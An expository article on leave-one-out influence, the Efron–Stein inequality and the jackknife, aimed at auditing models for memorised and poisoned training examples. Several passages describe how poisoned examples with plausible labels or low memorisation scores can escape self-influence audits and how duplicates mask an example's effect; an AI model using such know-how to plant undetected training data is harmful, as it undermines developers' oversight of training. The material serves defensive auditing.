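# Leave-one-out sensitivity as an audit for poisoned and memorised training data: the Efron–Stein inequality, the jackknife and data attribution

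## What does it mean for a model to depend on one training example?

Leave-one-out sensitivity is the change in a trained model's behaviour from removing one example from its training data and retraining. Statisticians began using it in the 1970s to find single observations that distorted a regression. Machine-learning researchers now use it, or approximations that need less computation, to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, a practice called data attribution.

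Much of the data that developers train on comes from the internet, and nobody reads it in full. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes how such datasets come to include measurement errors, wrong labels, rare cases, and examples that an adversary inserted to steer particular predictions. A model may also retain private text closely enough for outsiders to extract it. To look for such examples after training, an auditor needs a precise definition of how much the model depends on each example.

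### The leave-one-out effect

The dataset $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ is a list of $n$ examples. In classification, each example is a pair $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its label; for a language model, it is usually a passage of text. The *learner* $A$ is the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of passes over the data. It turns a dataset $S$ and a random seed $r$ into a trained model $A(S, r)$. The seed determines everything random in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. The learner is deterministic if the trained model does not depend on the seed.

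A *measurement* $m$ is one number read off the trained model. It can be the loss on a chosen query (an error score, where lower is better), the probability of a certain answer, or the accuracy over a whole test set. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, call this number the target function. Write $f(S, r) = m(A(S, r))$ for the measurement after training on $S$, and $S^{\setminus i}$ for the dataset with example $i$ removed. The *leave-one-out effect* of example $i$ is then

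$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_r[f(S, r)] - \mathbb{E}_r[f(S^{\setminus i}, r)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over seeds. For a deterministic learner the averages drop out.

The effect here is always the measurement with the example minus the measurement without it. A positive effect means that the example helps if the measurement is the probability of being right, and that it hurts if the measurement is a loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd reverse the order for a loss, so that helpful examples have positive effects. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) defines its influence scores by replacing example $i$ with a fresh draw from the same source, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed.

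An example's effect depends on the dataset, the learner and the measurement as well as the example itself, so nobody can determine it from the example alone.

### Other queries, the example itself, and membership

The choice of measurement depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose the worry is that example $i$ changed the model's answer to some other query $(x, y)$. The relevant quantity is the *cross-influence*, which for a classifier $h$ is

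$$\Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x) = y] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x) = y].$$

Here the probability is taken over the seed. When the query is the example's own input and label, the result is the example's *self-influence*, or memorisation score. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced the score and suggested counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A flexible model can fit this label if the picture is in the training set, but no model would call that cat a chair without having trained on the picture, so the score is close to 1.

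Feldman also shows that the memorisation score, averaged over the examples and over random draws of the dataset, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, because an example left out of training is equivalent to a test example. A learner that reaches 100% accuracy on its training data and 75% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.25.

An auditor concerned with privacy may instead ask whether an observer of the trained model could tell if the developer used example $i$. A membership test takes the model and returns 1 for "used" or 0 for "not used". This verdict is a number computed from the model, so it qualifies as a measurement. The leave-one-out effect on the verdict is the test's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which the privacy literature calls the attacker's advantage. Kulynych and colleagues equate the two in the replacement version.

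A crude membership test returns "used" whenever the model predicts $y_i$ at $x_i$. Its advantage is exactly Feldman's score, and the best available test does at least as well. A strongly memorised example is therefore always exposed to membership inference, but an example with a score of zero may be exposed too, since a better test can use the model's confidence or its weights.

### Memorised examples and poisoned examples

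A *memorised example* is one whose self-influence exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold is a convention, and while Feldman had mentioned 0.5, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used 0.25 in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Memorisation need not be a fault. Feldman argues that when a dataset contains many rare subpopulations, a learner has to memorise some lone examples, including useless ones, to come close to the best possible accuracy.

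A *poisoned example* is a training example that someone planted or altered to produce a behaviour the developer does not want. Whether an example is poisoned depends on its history, so measurements of the model cannot settle the question. An honest labelling mistake may do the same damage as a planted one. Still, a large effect on the unwanted behaviour is evidence of poisoning and a good reason to look at the example.

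Poison usually does its harm at inputs other than the poisoned example. A targeted attack harms the model's outputs on queries the attacker chose. An indiscriminate attack spreads the harm over the whole test distribution, so it is natural to measure it by summing over many test queries. Both call for measuring cross-influence. Averaging over seeds also matters, because an attacker cannot know the developer's seed and, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, has to craft examples that work across all seeds.

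Self-influence can still catch some poison, namely the kind that looks like the cat labelled "chair". It can miss a planted example with a plausible label, which the model would have predicted correctly anyway. Triantafillou and colleagues go through what happens when one removes a set of examples from training:

- with low self-influence and low cross-influence, nothing changes;
- with high self-influence and low cross-influence, the model fails on the removed examples and nowhere else;
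- with both high, it fails on the removed examples and does worse on others too.

They do not list low self-influence with high cross-influence, the combination that an auditor who ranks examples by memorisation score would miss.

That combination seems to be rare in ordinary text. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how much individual training texts influenced validation texts from a news corpus. Most validation texts received close to zero influence from any single training text, and training texts with small memorisation scores also had little influence on any other text. But a poisoner would deliberately choose texts that break this pattern, and nobody had done that with the news articles.

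Membership tests are also a poor way to check for poisoning. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a test may fail to detect a set of examples even though the model still has the behaviour they represent, because it learned that behaviour from similar examples.

### Two learners on five data points

Two very simple learners show how much these quantities can differ. Their training set has five examples, with inputs 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 and labels 2, 6, 5, 8 and 4.

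The sample mean does not use the inputs and predicts the average label, which is 5, for every query. Removing example $i$ changes the average to $(25 - y_i)/4$, so the leave-one-out effect on the prediction is $(y_i - 5)/4$ at every query.

The nearest-neighbour rule predicts the label of the closest training input. At the location of a training example, the closest input is the example itself, so the rule predicts that example's label. If the example is removed, the rule predicts the label of the next closest input there.

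| Example (input, label) | Mean: effect at any query | Nearest neighbour: effect at its own input | Nearest neighbour: effect at input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.75 | −4 | 0 |
| (2, 6) | +0.25 | +4 | 0 |
| (4, 5) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (7, 8) | +0.75 | +3 | +3 |
| (11, 4) | −0.25 | −4 | 0 |

For the mean, the effect of removing one example is its label's deviation from the average, divided by $n - 1$. If the labels stay in a fixed range, these effects shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows. This depends on the range being fixed. If the label 8 were changed to 1008, that one example would move the mean by about 200.

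For the nearest-neighbour rule, the effects are large and local. The example (7, 8) determines the answer for every query between 5.5 and 9 and has no effect outside that interval. More data elsewhere would not weaken this effect, but an exact copy of the example would, because removing one of the two copies then changes nothing, even though the model depends on the pair as much as it did on the single example. This is the simplest case of *masking*, where one example's effect is hidden by others that affect the model in the same way.

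If a prediction counts as correct only when it equals the label exactly, Feldman's score is 1 for all five examples under the nearest-neighbour rule and 0 for all five under the mean. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts each label correctly when the example is in its training set and incorrectly when it is not. The mean is wrong on four of the labels and right on the label 5, whether or not the example is included.

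But the mean does not protect against an observer who knows the other four labels. They can calculate that the average is 5 with the example (7, 8) and 4.25 without it, then tell from the published average whether the example was included.

Neural networks lie between these extremes. Feldman observes that, in the representation in their last hidden layer, they share some properties with nearest-neighbour rules and some with linear classifiers.

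### What the exact calculation costs

For a deterministic learner, finding the exact effect of every example takes $n + 1$ trainings: one on the full dataset and one for each deletion. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, already saw the $n + 1$ regressions as an obstacle, and showed that least squares does not need them. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, $\hat\beta$ the fitted coefficients, and $R_i$ the residual of example $i$, that is, its label minus the fitted value. Then

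$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i R_i}{1 - v_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i,$$

where $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ is the fit without example $i$. Everything on the right comes from a single fit to the full data. The sample mean is the special case in which every input is the constant 1, so that $v_i = 1/n$ and the formula returns $(y_i - \bar y)/(n - 1)$, as in the table.

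Cook tried the idea on a dataset that relates employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 changed the fitted coefficients most. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but deleting it changed the coefficients much less. A badly fitted point is therefore not always influential, so deletion provides information that the residuals alone do not. Cook and Weisberg (1982) developed the approach, which they called case-deletion diagnostics, in the book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace leave-one-out influence in machine learning to that book.

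Nearest-neighbour rules also have a fast exact method, but neural networks do not. Neural network training is also random, so two runs on identical data can give different predictions for the same query, and the auditor has to average over many runs to detect the effect of one deletion. Estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, and doing so for all $n$ examples takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$. Feldman and Zhang calculate that for 50,000 examples, a modest image dataset, getting $\sigma$ below 0.1 requires millions of training runs.

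A standard deviation of 0.1 is small enough to recognise a memorisation score of 0.5, but far too large to detect effects the size of those in the sample mean. With 50,000 examples, those effects are around 1/50,000, and by the same rule, detecting a single one would take about 2.5 billion runs.

Recent papers on language models give a sense of how much retraining is practical. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared their influence estimates with the outputs of GPT2-small models (124 million parameters) retrained on subsets of the data. They also applied their approximate method to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of a 70-billion-parameter model, where exact leave-one-out would require 3.8 million fine-tuning runs per seed. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reduces the computation by replaying one training run with a single sequence removed,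 repeating this for 50 sequences. Each replay measures the effect of removing a sequence within that run, but not the average effect over seeds.

In practice, then, auditors of large models work with estimates. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers usually justify a new estimator by its agreement with targets such as leave-one-out retraining. The Efron–Stein inequality, from statistical theory, also helps by bounding the variance of a measurement by a sum of squared single-example changes. But modern learners are random, depend on the order of their data, and can respond abruptly to small changes in it. Can an auditor of such a learner use leave-one-out effects, estimated without retraining for every example, to identify which examples the learner has memorised and which ones somebody planted?

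## What does the Efron–Stein inequality say, and why is it true?

If a developer trained a new model on a second dataset collected from the same sources, any measurement of it would differ somewhat from the same measurement of the first model. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of the measurement across such datasets, using only the changes from altering one training example at a time.

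### Two forms of the inequality

We treat the training examples as independent random inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$. For a deterministic learner, the measurement is a function of these inputs, $Z = f(X_1, \dots, X_n)$. We count the seed as one more input if the learner is random.

The replacement form compares $Z$ with what the measurement would have been if one input had come out differently. Let $X'_i$ be a fresh draw from the distribution of $X_i$, independent of everything else, and let $Z'_i$ be the measurement after $X'_i$ takes the place of $X_i$. Then

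$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) \le \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z'_i)^2\big].$$

The removal form needs no fresh draws. Let $Z_{-i}$ be any number computed from the other $n-1$ inputs. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) \le \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z_{-i})^2\big].$$

Lugosi (2004) proves both inequalities in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*. The right-hand side of each is the Efron–Stein sum. An obvious choice for $Z_{-i}$ is the measurement after retraining without example $i$. Then $Z - Z_{-i}$ is the leave-one-out effect $\Delta_i$, and the variance of $Z$ is at most the expected sum of the squared leave-one-out effects.

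With all inputs except $X_i$ fixed, $Z$ and $Z'_i$ are two independent draws of the same random quantity. If its variance is $v$, their expected squared difference is $2v$, because both draws vary, and the factor ½ corrects for this. The best guess of $Z$ from the other inputs alone is its average over $X_i$, written $E_i Z$, which has expected squared error $v$. Every other guess has a larger error, so the removal form follows from the replacement form, and the two sums are equal if $Z_{-i} = E_i Z$. *Bounding the variance* (2016), a chapter from the textbook on concentration inequalities by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, expresses the bound as a minimum over all possible choices of $Z_{-i}$.

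Retraining without the example is usually not the best guess, and the sum grows accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z_{-i})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - E_i Z)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(E_i Z - Z_{-i})^2\big].$$

The last term is large when having one fewer example shifts the measurement systematically. In an extreme case, the measurement just counts the training examples. It always equals $n$, so its variance is zero, but each removal lowers it by 1 and the sum is $n$. A milder version of this effect occurs whenever a model's loss falls steadily with more data.

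### The proof: splitting the measurement into pieces

The proof breaks $Z$ into a part for each input alone, a part for each pair of inputs, a part for each triple, and so on. With two inputs, the single-input parts are $E_2 Z - \mathbb{E}Z$, which depends only on $X_1$, and $E_1 Z - \mathbb{E}Z$, which depends only on $X_2$. What remains of $Z - \mathbb{E}Z$ after subtracting them is the part for the pair.

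For $n$ inputs, let $L_i Z = Z - E_i Z$ be the deviation of $Z$ from its average over input $i$. Trivially, $Z = E_i Z + L_i Z$. Doing this split for every input in turn produces $2^n$ pieces, one for each set $S$ of inputs:

$$Z = \sum_{S} Z_S, \qquad Z_S = \Big(\prod_{i \in S} L_i\Big)\Big(\prod_{i \notin S} E_i\Big) Z.$$

*The power of time reversal in Hamiltonian property testing* (2026), a paper on quantum systems, has a self-contained proof along these lines. Two properties of the pieces matter here. First, $Z_S$ depends only on the inputs in $S$, because the construction averages out all the others. Second, averaging $Z_S$ over any single input in $S$ gives zero, because deviations from an average average to zero. The piece for the empty set is the constant $\mathbb{E}Z$.

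Different pieces are therefore uncorrelated. If $S$ and $T$ are different sets, one of them, say $S$, contains an input $i$ that the other does not. When we average $Z_S Z_T$ over $X_i$ with the other inputs held fixed, $Z_T$ does not change and $Z_S$ averages to zero, so $\mathbb{E}[Z_S Z_T] = 0$.

The rest is counting. Write $\sigma_S^2$ for the variance of $Z_S$.

1. Because the pieces are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and $\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \sigma_S^2$. Each piece counts once.
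2. Replacing input $i$ does nothing to the pieces that do not contain $i$, so they cancel in $Z - Z'_i$. In a piece that contains $i$, the old and new values are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma_S^2$, so their expected squared difference is $2\sigma_S^2$. Pieces for different sets remain uncorrelated after the replacement. Therefore $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(Z - Z'_i)^2] = \sum_{S \ni i} \sigma_S^2$.
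3. Adding these up over all $i$ counts a piece once for every input in its set, which gives $\sum_S |S|\,\sigma_S^2$.

Every nonempty set has $|S| \ge 1$, so the sum is at least the variance. The proof also shows by how much it overshoots:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z'_i)^2\big] - \operatorname{Var}(Z) = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} (|S| - 1)\,\sigma_S^2.$$

Only pieces with two or more inputs contribute to the overshoot, so it measures interaction, meaning how much the effect of one input depends on the values of the others.

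Statisticians call this split the ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace it to Hoeffding in 1948 and, for numerical integration, to Sobol' in 1969. A shorter proof, which *Bounding the variance* credits to Rhee and Talagrand (1986), reveals the inputs one at a time and tracks how the expected value of $Z$ changes with each. It gives the inequality but not the formula for the overshoot.

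### Worked examples

The sample mean is $Z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_i$, where each label $X_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Replacing $X_i$ with $X'_i$ changes the mean by $(X_i - X'_i)/n$, and half the expected square of this change is $\sigma^2/n^2$. The $n$ terms add up to $\sigma^2/n$, which is exactly the variance of the mean. The bound is exact here because the mean is a sum of pieces that each depend on a single input.

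The product of two random signs is the opposite case. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Z = X_1 X_2$, which has variance 1. Redrawing $X_1$ flips $Z$ half the time, and a flip changes $Z$ by 2, or 4 when squared. Half the expected squared change is therefore $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot 4 = 1$. The term for $X_2$ is the same, so the sum is 2. Averaging $Z$ over either sign gives zero whatever the other is, so all the variance comes from the interaction between the signs, and the sum counts it once for each sign. For a product of $n$ signs, the variance is still 1 and the sum is $n$, which is the largest possible ratio of the sum to the variance.

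The nearest-neighbour rule is more like the sign example than the mean. Suppose the inputs come from a continuous distribution and the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The prediction at a query is one of the labels, so its variance is $\sigma^2$ however large the dataset is. Replacing example $i$ changes the prediction only if its old or new version is the closest to the query among all $n+1$ points, which has probability $2/(n+1)$. In that case the two predictions are independent labels, with expected squared difference $2\sigma^2$. Each term in the Efron–Stein sum is half the expected squared change, or $2\sigma^2/(n+1)$, so the sum is nearly twice the variance. The examples interact because whether a given label is used depends on the other examples.

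Hoyt and Owen call the ratio of the sum to the variance the *mean dimension* of the function. It is 1 for the sample mean, 2 for the product of two signs and just under 2 for the nearest-neighbour rule on a large dataset. They estimated it for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and the scores that enter the final layer had mean dimensions from 1.35 to 2.0. The network was therefore mostly using pixels one, two or three at a time. Even at a mean dimension of 2, pieces with 100 or more pixels can account for only about 1% of the variance. These estimates treat the pixels given to one trained network as the inputs. Estimating the mean dimension of a learner would require treating the training examples as the inputs and retraining after every replacement.

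### How large can the overshoot be?

One way to check the size of the overshoot is to replace inputs in pairs. Let $Z'_{ij}$ be the measurement after replacing both $X_i$ and $X_j$. The combination $Z - Z'_i - Z'_j + Z'_{ij}$ is zero if the two inputs do not interact. Deslandes and Houdré (2024), in *Variance Bounds*, derive an exact series for the variance that begins with the Efron–Stein sum, subtracts a correction for pairs, adds one for triples, and continues in this way up to all $n$ inputs. Stopping after the correction for pairs gives a lower bound:

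$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) \ge \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z'_i)^2\big] - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - Z'_i - Z'_j + Z'_{ij})^2\big].$$

For the two signs, the correction is 1, so the exact variance is $2 - 1 = 1$. A learner with 50,000 training examples has about 1.25 billion pairs of examples, too many for anyone to compute the correction by retraining.

When a formula for the learner is available, Maurer (2017), in *A Bernstein-type inequality for functions of bounded interaction*, gives a simpler limit on the overshoot for bounded functions. For each pair, he takes the largest value the squared pair difference can reach, then sums these values over all pairs and maximises the total over datasets. If this maximum is $J^2$, the overshoot is at most $J^2/4$. This limit can be far above the true overshoot. For the two signs, the limit is 8 and the true overshoot is 1.

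### What the inequality assumes

The inequality requires independent inputs and a measurement with finite variance. Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Efron_Stein_Inequality*, a proof in which a computer checks every step, gives the full conditions: there are finitely many inputs, they and their replacements are all independent, each replacement has the same distribution as the input it replaces, and the measurement is a measurable function (a technical condition that any computable measurement meets) with a finite expected square. A probability or an accuracy always has finite variance because it lies between 0 and 1. A loss can be unbounded, so its variance may not be finite.

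Independence is the assumption that training data is most likely to break. Suppose a web crawler saves the same page $n$ times, and the measurement is the average of some number over the $n$ copies. Removing one copy doesn't change the average, so the sum in the removal form is zero. But a different page would have given a different average, so the variance is that of the number for a single page, and the inequality fails. Treating all the copies as one input restores independence, but each term then measures the effect of removing a group of copies rather than a single file.

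The inequality also depends on how the replacement values are chosen. In *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs*, Baslingker and Virág (2026) let the new value of an input depend on the old one. They compare the mean squared change in the function when all the inputs are replaced together with the sum of the mean squared changes when they are replaced one at a time. With independent replacements, the first is at most the second, which is the usual inequality multiplied by two. This still holds if each old and new value are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but it can fail if they merely have the same distribution. In their counterexample, the inputs are random angles, the function is the sine of their sum, and each replacement rotates an angle by the same small amount. Rotating all $n$ angles changes the sine by about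 $n$ times as much as rotating one, so the squared change is about $n^2$ times as large. The sum of the $n$ single squared changes is only about $n$ times as large as one of them, so it is too small by a factor of about $n$. An auditor who made the same slight edit to every training example, one at a time, could likewise underestimate the effect of making all the edits together.

The Efron–Stein inequality does not require several conditions that statistical theorems often need. The inputs can have different distributions, which suits training sets that mix books, code and web pages, as long as each replacement comes from the same source as the original. The measurement can be unbounded and need not be smooth, so it can jump when one example changes, as a classifier's predicted label can.

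*Bounding the variance* gives a standard example in which the function has jumps. Let $Z$ be the length of the longest increasing subsequence of $n$ random numbers in a row, meaning the most numbers one can pick from left to right with each larger than the last. Removing a number either shortens this length by 1 or leaves it unchanged. It can shorten the length only if the number belongs to every longest subsequence, and at most $Z$ numbers do. The squared changes therefore add up to at most $Z$, and the removal form gives $\operatorname{Var}(Z) \le \mathbb{E}Z$, which is about $2\sqrt{n}$. The true variance grows only like $n^{1/3}$. With a million numbers, the bound is about 2,000 and $n^{1/3}$ is 100, so the bound is far too large. However, it takes only three lines to derive, and mathematicians found the true order much harder to establish.

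### From symmetric statistics to any function

The original theorem, from Efron and Stein's *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance* (1981), was about symmetric functions of independent, identically distributed observations. It did not cover functions such as the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which also depends on the order of the numbers. Efron and Stein wanted to know whether the jackknife, a popular way of estimating variance from one dataset, was biased, and they proved that it tends to be too high. Their version had some extra conditions and, according to *Bounding the variance*, a constant that later work improved.

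Steele (1986), in *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics*, proved the replacement form, with the factor ½, for any function of $n$ variables. He applied it to the longest common subsequence of two random strings, where order again matters. For strings of $n$ coin flips each, changing one flip alters the length by at most 1, so the inequality gives a variance of at most $n/2$. Steele assumed that the variables have the same distribution, a condition that later textbooks dropped. The Archive of Formal Proofs points out that the result most textbooks call the Efron–Stein inequality is Steele's.

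This extension is essential for neural networks because the trained model usually depends on the order in which the learner processes the examples. Such a learner is not symmetric, so the 1981 theorem does not apply to it. In Steele's version, $X_i$ can be the example that the learner processes in position $i$.

### One term describes a position, not an example

The terms of the Efron–Stein sum also appear in variance-based sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find which uncertain inputs of a simulation account for the variation in its output. The *first-order Sobol' index* of an input is the share of variance due to that input alone, $\sigma_{\{i\}}^2/\operatorname{Var}(Z)$. The *total index* also includes every interaction involving that input. Step 2 of the proof shows that the total index is one term of the Efron–Stein sum, divided by the variance. Equivalently, as *Factor Importance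 Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) explains, it is the share of variance that remains, on average, once all the other inputs are fixed.

An auditor cannot single out a training example by looking for the largest total index, because the expectation in each term averages over both the old and new values of $X_i$. The term covers everything that could have filled position $i$, weighted by its probability, and gives no special role to the example that did fill it.

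If the learner is symmetric and all examples come from the same source, all $n$ terms are equal. For example, suppose the source produces each of the five labels in the earlier table (2, 6, 5, 8 and 4) equally often. Its variance is 4, so for the mean of five labels every term is $4/25 = 0.16$. These equal terms don't show how much the leave-one-out effects differ between labels, which in that table range from −0.75 to +0.75.

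Rare examples have very little weight in the average. Suppose one in every thousand examples from a source raises the measurement by 1 and the rest have no effect. Each position's term is then about 0.001, even if that position happens to hold one of the rare examples. The square of that example's own effect is 1, which is about a thousand times larger.

This also limits a common use of the total index. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that an analyst can safely set an input with a small total index to any reasonable constant. The constant has to be reasonable because the index is an average over plausible values, but someone who plants a training example can choose an implausible one.

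For learners that depend on order, or datasets that mix sources, the terms can differ. Late positions in training might matter more than early ones, or positions filled from a certain forum more than those filled from an encyclopaedia. This is useful information about positions and sources, but to learn about the example itself, the auditor has to keep the actual dataset and measure $\Delta_i$ on it. The question for the jackknife is whether the squares of the $n$ effects from a single dataset also give a good estimate of the whole sum.

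### Exponential versions

A bound on the variance limits large deviations only weakly. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the variance is at most $c$, the probability that $Z$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $c/t^2$. For $t = 6\sqrt{c}$, this bound is about 2.8%. Many functions of independent inputs have much thinner tails than the bound allows.

Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities Using the Entropy Method*, obtained exponential bounds from a stronger condition. For a given dataset, let $V_+$ be the sum of the expected squared changes from replacing each input, counting only the replacements that lower $Z$. The Efron–Stein inequality is equivalent to the statement that the variance is at most the average of $V_+$ over datasets. If $V_+$ stays below $c$ for every dataset, then

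$$\Pr[Z > \mathbb{E}Z + t] \le e^{-t^2/4c}.$$

At $t = 6\sqrt{c}$ this is $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,000. The same bound holds for deviations below the mean if we count the replacements that raise $Z$.

The condition on every dataset is hard to satisfy, and later work relaxed it. Maurer puts the average Efron–Stein sum back into the exponent and adds a correction for interaction that is zero for sums. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, derive a version for removing inputs, which they consider better suited to estimation from a finite dataset. Because their conditions average over the data distribution, they can handle ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) with unbounded labels, where a single extreme label can move the fit by any amount.

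Like the variance bound, these averaged conditions can miss the influence of a rare or planted example, because such an example hardly affects the average. The older *bounded difference inequality* covers these examples. It assumes that replacing input $i$ never changes $Z$ by more than a constant $c_i$, whatever the old value, the new value and the rest of the dataset. The probability that $Z$ exceeds its mean by at least $t$ is then at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. If an auditor can establish such a constant, it applies to the example actually in position $i$, even if an attacker chose that example.

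## When can the jackknife estimate the bound from a single dataset?

The Efron–Stein sum is an average over all the datasets that a source could have produced, but an auditor has only one. The jackknife estimates the sum from that dataset by leaving out each example in turn. *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) reports that Quenouille introduced the jackknife in 1949 to estimate bias, and that Tukey adapted it in 1958 to estimate variance.

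### The estimate on two small datasets

Let $Z_{(i)}$ be the measurement after retraining without example $i$, and let $Z_{(\cdot)}$ be the average of these $n$ values. The jackknife variance estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(Z_{(i)} - Z_{(\cdot)}\big)^2.$$

For the mean of the five labels 2, 6, 5, 8 and 4, the leave-one-out means are 5.75, 4.75, 5, 4.25 and 5.25. Their average is 5, their squared deviations add up to 1.25, and multiplying by 4/5 gives a jackknife estimate of 1. The textbook formula for the variance of a mean, which divides the sample variance by $n$, also gives 5/5 = 1. The two always agree for a mean, but the jackknife also works for measurements that have no such formula.

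One of these is the correlation between two variables. Efron and Gong list the average admission test score and average undergraduate grade of the 1973 entering class at 15 American law schools. The correlation between scores and grades is 0.776. Leaving out one school at a time gives correlations from 0.731 to 0.893, and the jackknife variance estimate is 0.0203, or a standard error of 0.143. A formula that assumes normally distributed data gives 0.115.

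One of the 15 schools accounts for 63% of the sum of squares, so this estimate of how much the correlation would vary between samples depends mostly on that school. Its students had high grades but below-average test scores, and the correlation rises to 0.893 without it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Write $Z_{n-1}$ for the measurement of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. For a symmetric function of independent, identically distributed examples, Efron and Stein proved that

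$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \big(Z_{(i)} - Z_{(\cdot)}\big)^2\right] \ge \operatorname{Var}(Z_{n-1}).$$

The sample size on the right is $n-1$ because the proof uses one example as a spare. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a work on randomised matrix computations, derives the result in a few lines from the replacement form of the Efron–Stein inequality:

1. The sum of squared deviations equals $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}(Z_{(i)} - Z_{(j)})^2$, by ordinary algebra.
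2. The datasets behind $Z_{(i)}$ and $Z_{(j)}$ have $n-2$ examples in common. The first also contains example $j$, and the second contains example $i$ instead. Going from one to the other therefore replaces one example with an independent draw from the same source. Symmetry means that the position of the new example does not matter.
3. Every pair has the same expected squared difference, $q$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected sum is $(n-1)q/2$. This is exactly the Efron–Stein sum for a dataset of $n-1$ examples.

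Under these conditions, the sum of squared deviations is an unbiased estimate of the Efron–Stein bound at sample size $n-1$, so on average it exceeds the variance by as much as the bound does.

The factor $(n-1)/n$ in $\hat V$ converts a variance at sample size $n-1$ into one at sample size $n$, assuming that variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as it does for a mean. The theorem does not cover this conversion, which is why Efron and Stein wrote only that the usual estimate "tends" to be biased upward.

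The step is safe for many classical statistics. A *U-statistic* is the average of a fixed function over all subsets of $k$ observations. The sample variance is a U-statistic because it averages half the squared difference over all pairs. Wang shows in *Extrapolation Techniques in U-statistic Variance Estimation* that the variance of a U-statistic falls at least as fast as $1/n$, so the correction never removes the upward bias and usually adds to it.

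Suppose a learner always starts from the same weights and trains only on complete batches of 100 examples, discarding the remainder. With exactly 100 examples, it trains on all of them. If we leave out any one, there is no complete batch, so the model stays at its initial weights. All the $Z_{(i)}$ are then equal and the jackknife estimate is zero, even though the trained model does vary with the data. The theorem still holds because the variance at 99 examples is zero, but the conversion to 100 fails. The median has a milder version of this problem, because it behaves slightly differently for even and odd sample sizes. Yang and Kolassa (2021), in *The Impact of Application of the Jackknife to the Sample Median*, show that this difference is enough to make the jackknife's bias correction unreliable.

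The theorem also concerns only the average over datasets, and any one estimate may be far from that average. Wang simulated the sample variance of ten observations from a distribution with two peaks. The true variance of this statistic was about 1.3. The jackknife estimates of it averaged 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, larger than the true value. With 100 observations, the average estimate was within 1% of the true value, but the standard deviation was still about a quarter of that value.

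### Why the jackknife fails for the median

The jackknife is *consistent* for a smooth measurement like the sample variance, meaning that its estimate closes in on the true value as $n$ grows, but it is not consistent for the median.

Take the six labels 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, whose median is 6, halfway between the two middle values. Removing any of the three lower labels makes the median 7, and removing any of the three upper ones makes it 5. The six retrained medians therefore take only two values, each at a distance of 1 from their average, and the estimate is $\frac{5}{6} \cdot 6 = 5$. For any even $n$, the same argument gives

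$$\hat V = \frac{n-1}{4}\,(\text{gap between the two middle values})^2.$$

If the label 7 had been 5.2, the gap would have been 0.2 instead of 2, and the estimate would have been 0.05 instead of 5. The other labels don't affect the estimate as long as they stay on the same side of the middle. A larger dataset narrows the gap, but the estimate still depends on a single gap, and its relative error does not shrink.

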